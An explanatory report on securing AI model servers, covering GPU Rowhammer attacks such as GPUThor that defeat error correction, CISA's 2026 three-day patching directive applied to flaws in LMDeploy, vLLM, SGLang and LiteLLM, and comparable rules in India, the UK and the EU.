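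Error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The version on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Every flip in the 2025 experiment affected a single bit, so ECC would have corrected them all. In response, NVIDIA advised owners to turn on ECC, as TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reported.

Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on their A6000 by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%. It also took up 6.5% of the memory, or about 3 gigabytes. A company that needed 100 such cards would need roughly 3 to 11 more to handle the same traffic, and a model that had barely fit on a card might no longer fit. These losses are modest, so in 2025 an operator who shared cards among strangers had little reason to leave ECC off.

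### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

By 2026, other researchers had used Rowhammer to change the tables a GPU uses to find its data. This let an ordinary program read and alter the host's main memory and take over the machine. ECC still stopped these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed how to concentrate memory reads on the rows that matter while still misleading the built-in defence.

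| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | What the researchers achieved | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU and took over the host | Yes |

With so many flips, some fall in the same small group of data. Across four card models with ECC off, the researchers counted 387 groups with two wrong bits and two groups with three. ECC can detect two wrong bits in a group but not repair them, and three can make it "correct" the data to a wrong value without warning.

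On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, as Lin and colleagues assume from earlier work on cloud systems, the server is down about 23% of the time. The GPU also replaces a damaged memory row with a spare after each error, and each bank has only eight. Within 18 hours the card had used all the spares in one bank and reported itself as defective, though its memory had no ordinary fault.

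Taking over the host required four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. The researchers found 27 usable places in the card's memory. In one, the GPU failed to detect a triple error, and the attack succeeded even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. The other 26 involved double errors, which the GPU detects, but it needs about 10 milliseconds to stop the program and the attack finishes in under 1 millisecond. The double-error attack works only if the IOMMU is off, which is often the default on Ubuntu systems.

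OSG (2026), a group of research institutions that share computing power, summarised NVIDIA's August 2026 notice for its members, saying that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem and that owners should combine ECC with the IOMMU. NVIDIA advises that a correctly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. That fits 26 of the 27 places, but the remaining one shows that the limit is not absolute. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the exploit code's public release date.

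GPUThor had no CVE when OSG wrote, so scanners that match CVEs to software versions could not flag affected cards. Administrators have to search their inventory by card and memory type instead. The attack worked on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. It flipped no bits on the newer GDDR6 cards that Lin and colleagues tested, or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in the data-centre GPUs that run most large models. A stronger attack might still succeed on those cards, since they also rely on error-correcting codes that several simultaneous errors can defeat.

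Renters may not be able to follow even the basic advice to turn on ECC. Lin and colleagues rented their A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards from a provider that gave them no way to do so. They estimate that the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four cards in their study, would suffer an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes with ECC enabled.

Monitoring can help, because a sudden rise in corrected errors or replaced rows suggests that someone is hammering the memory. But the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and an undetected triple error doesn't trigger a row replacement. Owners can get more protection by restricting who uses the affected cards. A customer who rents time on a card can start the attack at once, while one who only sends text to a model must first break into the engine. Until the cards are replaced, it is safest to reserve each one for a single trusted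 team.

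## The US three-day patching rule applied to AI servers

CISA's Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for US federal agencies to install patches. Each deadline depends on both the flaw and the machine, and the shortest is three days. Agencies must be meeting all of the deadlines by 7 December 2026. Private companies that run AI servers can mostly decide for themselves how quickly to patch.

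### Who has to follow the directive

A binding operational directive is an order to the civilian agencies of the executive branch. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It covers systems that an outside company runs for an agency, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains. Contractors have to comply only if their contract requires it, but agencies must review their contracts for necessary changes. A company that hosts a language model for a federal agency may therefore have to meet the deadlines under its next contract, though they do not apply to its service for private customers.

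CISA revoked two older orders at the same time. According to Automox, which sells patching software, BOD 19-02 gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing machines, and BOD 22-01 gave them roughly two weeks to fix anything in the KEV catalog. Even then, CISA sometimes set shorter deadlines. It added CVE-2026-42208, a LiteLLM flaw that let strangers read a gateway's stored keys, to the catalog on Friday 8 May 2026, with a due date of Monday 11 May (NVD, 2026). In June, CISA added a fixed method for deciding which flaws need a three-day deadline, and formal permission to postpone low-risk fixes.

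SecurityWeek reported that BOD 22-01 did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. CISA set short deadlines again before December. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported one for PHP, a language that many websites use, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*.

### Four questions and sixteen combinations

For each flaw on each machine, an agency needs the answers to four questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them as follows:

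- Exposure: can people who have not logged in, or whom the agency does not trust, reach the machine over a public network?
- KEV status: is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Automation: can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting the flaw?
- Control: does the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software (or all the information on the system), or only part of it?

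CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Only the agency running the machine can answer the first, because it depends on where the machine is. The four answers give 16 possible combinations.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |
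| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The check is a forensic triage, a quick investigation of whether someone has already broken in.

The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* correctly reported that a flaw needs a fix within three days if it meets at least three of the four criteria, but accounts from two security suppliers contradict this table. Automox wrote that a KEV-listed, automatable flaw giving total control gets a longer deadline on a machine that is not exposed, but the deadline is still three days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) described three days as the deadline for every KEV-listed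 flaw that gives total control, but the table allows 14 days if the flaw is neither exposed nor automatable. An agency that followed Automox's version could miss a deadline, while one that followed Tenable's would only patch some flaws sooner than required.

A deadline can change while the agency is working on the fix. Taking a machine off the internet often lengthens the deadline, and a new KEV listing often shortens it. Automox reports that the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first, and that a machine counts as exposed unless the agency can show otherwise. CISA will reconsider the deadlines every year and may shorten them if attackers' AI improves.

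### Looking for an intruder before patching

CISA requires the forensic check because "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor", according to its press release. For example, the attackers who left their own SSH key on a LiteLLM gateway would have kept their access after an upgrade.

Inside Privacy summarises CISA's recommended schedule, which starts when a flaw enters the KEV catalog. Within two hours, the agency works out whether it needs the check and sets up a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected systems. Between two and 24 hours, it saves evidence that would vanish if the machine lost power, and then patches. Staff start isolating affected machines at the sixth hour, analyse the evidence on the second day and write a report on the third.

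Copying a model server's memory before patching can preserve evidence of an intrusion. Replacing a vLLM container, the usual way to upgrade, stops the old process and erases its memory. An intruder's program that ran only in that memory would be lost, along with the best record of what it had done. Copying 2,000 gigabytes of main memory to storage at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, so the agency has time to do this first. An agency that uses confidential computing has to install a memory-copying tool inside the protected environment before an emergency.

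### How quickly attackers and defenders move

Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from the security company Checkmarx showing that the median time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days in 2026. When attackers exploit a flaw, they therefore often do so before a monthly patching round. The median can include only the small share of flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw is attacked within two days.

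Defenders have become slower to fix flaws. Heaton and Tenable both cite Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed 26% of KEV-listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. About 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw, more than began with stolen passwords. The figures for attackers and defenders come from different companies and cover different flaws, so the difference between them does not reliably measure how long systems are exposed. But the gap between the attackers' two days and the defenders' 43 is too large to be explained by differences in method.

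CISA gives AI as a reason for the new deadlines, saying that attackers' use of it "may further narrow the time defenders have". AI also increases the number of patches. TechFinitive's *CISA issues guidance on how organisations can handle the "Patch Apocalypse"* describes security teams and independent researchers using it to find flaws that had long gone unnoticed. An agency that treated all these flaws as urgent would have less time for the few that attackers exploit.

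Letting agencies delay some fixes is therefore as important as the three-day deadline. CISA tried the method on one large civilian agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). Only 1% of the flaws on the agency's machines needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

### The attack on LMDeploy

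The most precisely documented fast attack on AI software targeted LMDeploy, an inference engine. Some of the models it runs accept pictures, which users can send as links. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy fetched any link without checking where it led. An attacker could therefore send a link to an address inside the company's network, and LMDeploy would request it from within. This is called server-side request forgery. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security reported the flaw, CVE-2026-33626, on 4 February 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-33626*. He reported one of the SGLang flaws the same day.

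GitHub added the advisory to its main database on 21 April. The security company Sysdig then set up a honeypot running the vulnerable software. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) puts the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. The first link pointed to the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give a server temporary keys to its owner's cloud account. Other links tested for databases and a management page on the same machine, and one contacted a public callback service to check whether the server could reach the internet. The attacker also tried an LMDeploy command that disconnects one engine from another.

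No attack code was public at the time. Sysdig concludes that the advisory gave enough detail to build an attack, because it named the file, the parameter and the missing check. It also concludes that a language model could turn such an advisory into a working attack. That is plausible, but nothing in Sysdig's account shows that this attacker used a language model.

The figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes depends on where the count begins.

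| Publication of the flaw | Time (UTC) | Time until the first recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on LMDeploy's own GitHub page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours |
| CVE record | 20 April, 20:29 | 31 hours |
| Advisory in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig leaves out the first date because people can find such an advisory only by watching that project. An LMDeploy operator could reasonably do that, and would have had three and a half days. But Sysdig set up the honeypot only after the last of these dates, so it could not have recorded an earlier attack. An attack on a decoy also doesn't show that any real company lost data.

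CISA rated the flaw described in the CVE Program's *LMDeploy Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via Vision-Language Image Loading* (2026) as automatable but giving an attacker only partial control. The flaw was not in the KEV catalog when Sysdig reported the attack. Under the new rule, an agency with an exposed server would have 14 days to fix it, about 27 times as long as the attacker took to exploit it. A KEV listing would cut the deadline to three days, which would still be too slow to stop this attack.

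Other safeguards would have worked faster than a patch. Amazon's cloud lets owners require a session token for the metadata service, and an attacker could not have used this flaw to request one. Sysdig considers that setting the most valuable single defence against such flaws. Operators could also have removed image links at a proxy, switched off the picture models or limited outgoing connections.

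The "partial" rating is also questionable. The flaw gives an attacker little control over LMDeploy itself, but an attacker with keys to the cloud account may be able to access the company's stored models and training data. If CISA had rated the control as total, the deadline for an exposed server would have been three days.

### The rule applied to six AI flaws

The next table applies the rule to the LMDeploy flaw and five others. CISA's ratings for the real flaws come from public CVE records, including those for vLLM and SGLang's chat-template flaw and the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). The rating for SGLang's broker flaw comes from the copy of its record in the GCVE database (2026). The driver flaw is hypothetical and lets someone who can already run a program on a server take full control of that server. The table assumes that only the LiteLLM flaw is in the KEV catalog.

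| Flaw | Assumed server | Automatable | Control | Deadline | Deadline if exposure were the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-33626 | Public picture chat, exposed | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-22778 | Public video service, exposed | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| SGLang's broker, CVE-2026-3059 | Port open to the internet, exposed | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
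| SGLang's chat template, CVE-2026-5760 | Internal research server, not exposed | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | Gateway for staff only, not exposed | Yes | Total | 3 days and a check | 3 days and a check |
| GPU driver, local flaw | Training server, not exposed | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |

CISA rated all five real flaws as automatable and four as giving attackers total control. Public AI services probably need three-day fixes more often than the machines at CISA's test agency, where the share was 1%. The size of the difference is uncertain because these five flaws are well known partly for being serious.

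In most rows of the table, the deadline depends mainly on exposure. An agency that blocks the SGLang broker's port from the internet gets 60 days to patch instead of three, which is reasonable because outsiders can no longer reach the flaw. Blocking internet access to LiteLLM doesn't extend the deadline, because attackers are already exploiting its flaw and an intruder elsewhere in the network could still reach the gateway.

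### What counts as exposed

Whether a vLLM server counts as exposed is hard to decide when it has no public address and sits behind a company's internet-facing gateway, which is a very common arrangement. A stranger who signs up for the service can't connect to vLLM directly, but can send it a link to a malicious video through the gateway.

Inside Privacy reports that agencies have to label machines that outsiders can reach at a routable address, meaning one that works across the internet. By that test, the vLLM server is not exposed and has 60 days. CERT/CC's broader definition covers any machine "accessible to unauthenticated or untrusted entities via public networks", wherever the machine is. An agency could read "accessible" to include requests that arrive through a gateway, which would make the deadline three days. That reading fits this flaw better, because the gateway passes the attack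 on unless someone has set it to reject video.

Network exposure also does not reliably indicate the risk from attacks that arrive in files. Attackers can exploit SGLang's chat-template flaw when a researcher loads a malicious model, even on a server with no public address. They can exploit the flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit the same way, through container images. An agency that downloads models from public sites would be unwise to use the full 60 days unless it checks those files first.

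CISA's answer on automation is also uncertain for the chat-template flaw. An attacker can automate the request that triggers the flaw, but not a person's decision to download and load the model. If CISA answered "no", operators would have 14 days instead of three to patch an exposed server, and could leave an internal one until its next upgrade. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), warns that information about automation and control may be incomplete or hard for an organisation to verify.

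### Flaws without a patch, a listing or an agreed CVE

Wiley Rein points out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch. SGLang's broker flaw had none for up to 27 days, so an agency with an exposed server could not have patched it within the three-day deadline. The rule still works in such cases if the agency can block access to the flaw. Blocking the port within those three days would have moved the deadline to 60 days, and the patch would have arrived in time.

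The three-day rule works less well if the vulnerable part has to stay open to the public. For listed flaws, CISA's standard instruction is to apply the supplier's mitigations, or to stop using the product if there are none. Its guidance also tells agencies to contact CISA if they would have severe difficulty installing a patch. Agencies using Red Hat's version of vLLM might have needed to do so, because Red Hat's first fixed build came 24 days after the advisory. An agency with a public video service would have had to switch to the vLLM developers' own release, block video or stop the service.

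Attackers may also exploit a flaw before CISA lists it. CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection*, from Uganda's computer emergency team, reports attacks on CVE-2026-42208 36 hours after disclosure and before the KEV listing. The listing hardly affects the deadline for an exposed gateway, because an automatable flaw that gives total control gets three days either way, but it does affect whether an agency must do the forensic check. An agency that patched on the third day, before the listing, would not yet have been required to look for an intruder, even though attacks had been under way for a day and a half. Any operator that patches an exposed gateway after the first reported attacks has good reason to do the check anyway.

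For a flaw outside the KEV catalog, the time limit for patching starts when the agency finds the flaw on a machine, but many scanners leave out disputed CVEs. An agency could therefore have an open Ray dashboard for years without the time limit starting. The same can happen with libraries that scanners miss, such as the copy of FFmpeg inside vLLM's containers. GPUThor had no CVE when OSG described it, so the rule would have set no deadline for the affected cards.

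### Running jobs and postponed driver updates

Most training servers are not exposed, so their operators have at least 60 days to patch a flaw that is outside the KEV catalog. That is longer than the 30-day training job in the section on NIST's overlay, so the operator can wait for the job to end. The rule conflicts with the job only if CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, which shortens the deadline to 14 days, or to three if the flaw is automatable and gives total control. Even then, stopping at a checkpoint would delay the job by only a few hours, so a developer with working checkpoints has little reason to ask for an exception.

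An agency only has to fix the hypothetical driver flaw at its next major upgrade, so there is no fixed deadline. That suits a cluster whose users all belong to one trusted team, because a driver update takes whole servers out of service. But an agency that seldom upgrades could leave the flaw in place for years without breaking the rule. The rule also rates each flaw separately, even though the driver flaw could be much more dangerous in combination with another. For example, an attacker who gets into vLLM through a video could then use the driver flaw to take over the host.

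If CISA added the driver flaw to its KEV catalog, the patching deadline would be 14 days. CISA set a deadline of about two weeks in August for a similar flaw, an old one in the Linux component libuser that helps only attackers who are already on the machine. According to ComplianceHub (2026), four of the six flaws CISA listed in that batch had two-week deadlines and two had three-day deadlines.

The driver flaw is more urgent on a server that rents GPU time to the public, because an attacker only needs to run a program there, and anyone with a payment card can do that. Such customers are plausibly "untrusted entities" who reach the machine over a public network. If the server counts as exposed, the deadline is 14 days even if the flaw is not listed.

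### Whether haste does more harm than good

Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. A hurried patch can also cause an outage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI software is younger than Windows and changes faster. vLLM's developers published two emergency patches within days of releasing version 0.20.0, and anyone who installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the day it appeared received malware.

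Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies should be able to do the work in three days and that CISA would help those that struggle, according to The Record. The earlier examples suggest he is right about most AI components. A gateway restarts quickly, and upgrading 40 model copies or the drivers on 100 servers fits into 72 hours if work starts immediately. Weekends are a bigger problem because the directive counts calendar days. When CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw on a Friday, an agency whose engineers came back on Monday had one day left.

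CrowdStrike's update did so much damage partly because it went to customers' machines all at once. Even for an urgent patch, a team can keep a short canary stage and block the vulnerable feature in the meantime. How much testing is worth the wait depends on what an outage and a break-in would each cost. If skipping the longer tests adds a 5% chance of a four-hour outage at $10,000 an hour, the expected loss is $2,000. If a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting for those tests is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.04 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. That is very unlikely for an exposed server with a flaw that attackers are already using, but it may well be true for an internal server with an unlisted flaw, where the directive allows 60 days or more.

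### Rules in India, the UK and the EU

Indian guidance of May 2026 uses a 12-hour limit. Counted from when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database, this limit would have expired 31 minutes before the first recorded attack on LMDeploy. It is also much harder to meet than a three-day limit. Rolling out the 40-copy upgrade would leave less than eight hours for building and testing, and a service that could spare only one copy at a time would need more than 16 hours for the rollout alone. To act within 12 hours, most operators of large models would have to block a port or switch off a feature, then install the patch later.

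The UK has warned organisations to prepare for a wave of patches, but its warning is more about the number of patches than how quickly they must be applied. If a team had spent two working days on each of the 37 vLLM advisories GitLab had listed by October, that single component would have taken 74 days, about a third of one engineer's working time. The team could save most of that time by combining the less urgent fixes, which CISA's longer deadlines allow.

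The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on suppliers instead of users. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer has 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The Act's broader duties on handling vulnerabilities start on 11 December 2027.

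Volunteers who contribute to a free project are largely outside the Act. Stewards, which the Act defines as foundations or companies that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use, have lighter duties than manufacturers and must report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. A company that sells a product built on vLLM or LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer and has the full reporting duty. These reports could help CISA and others learn of attacks sooner, but the first ones go to authorities rather than the public, so an operator may still not hear of an exploited flaw until the supplier publishes an advisory. The Act also sets no deadline for operators to install the fix.
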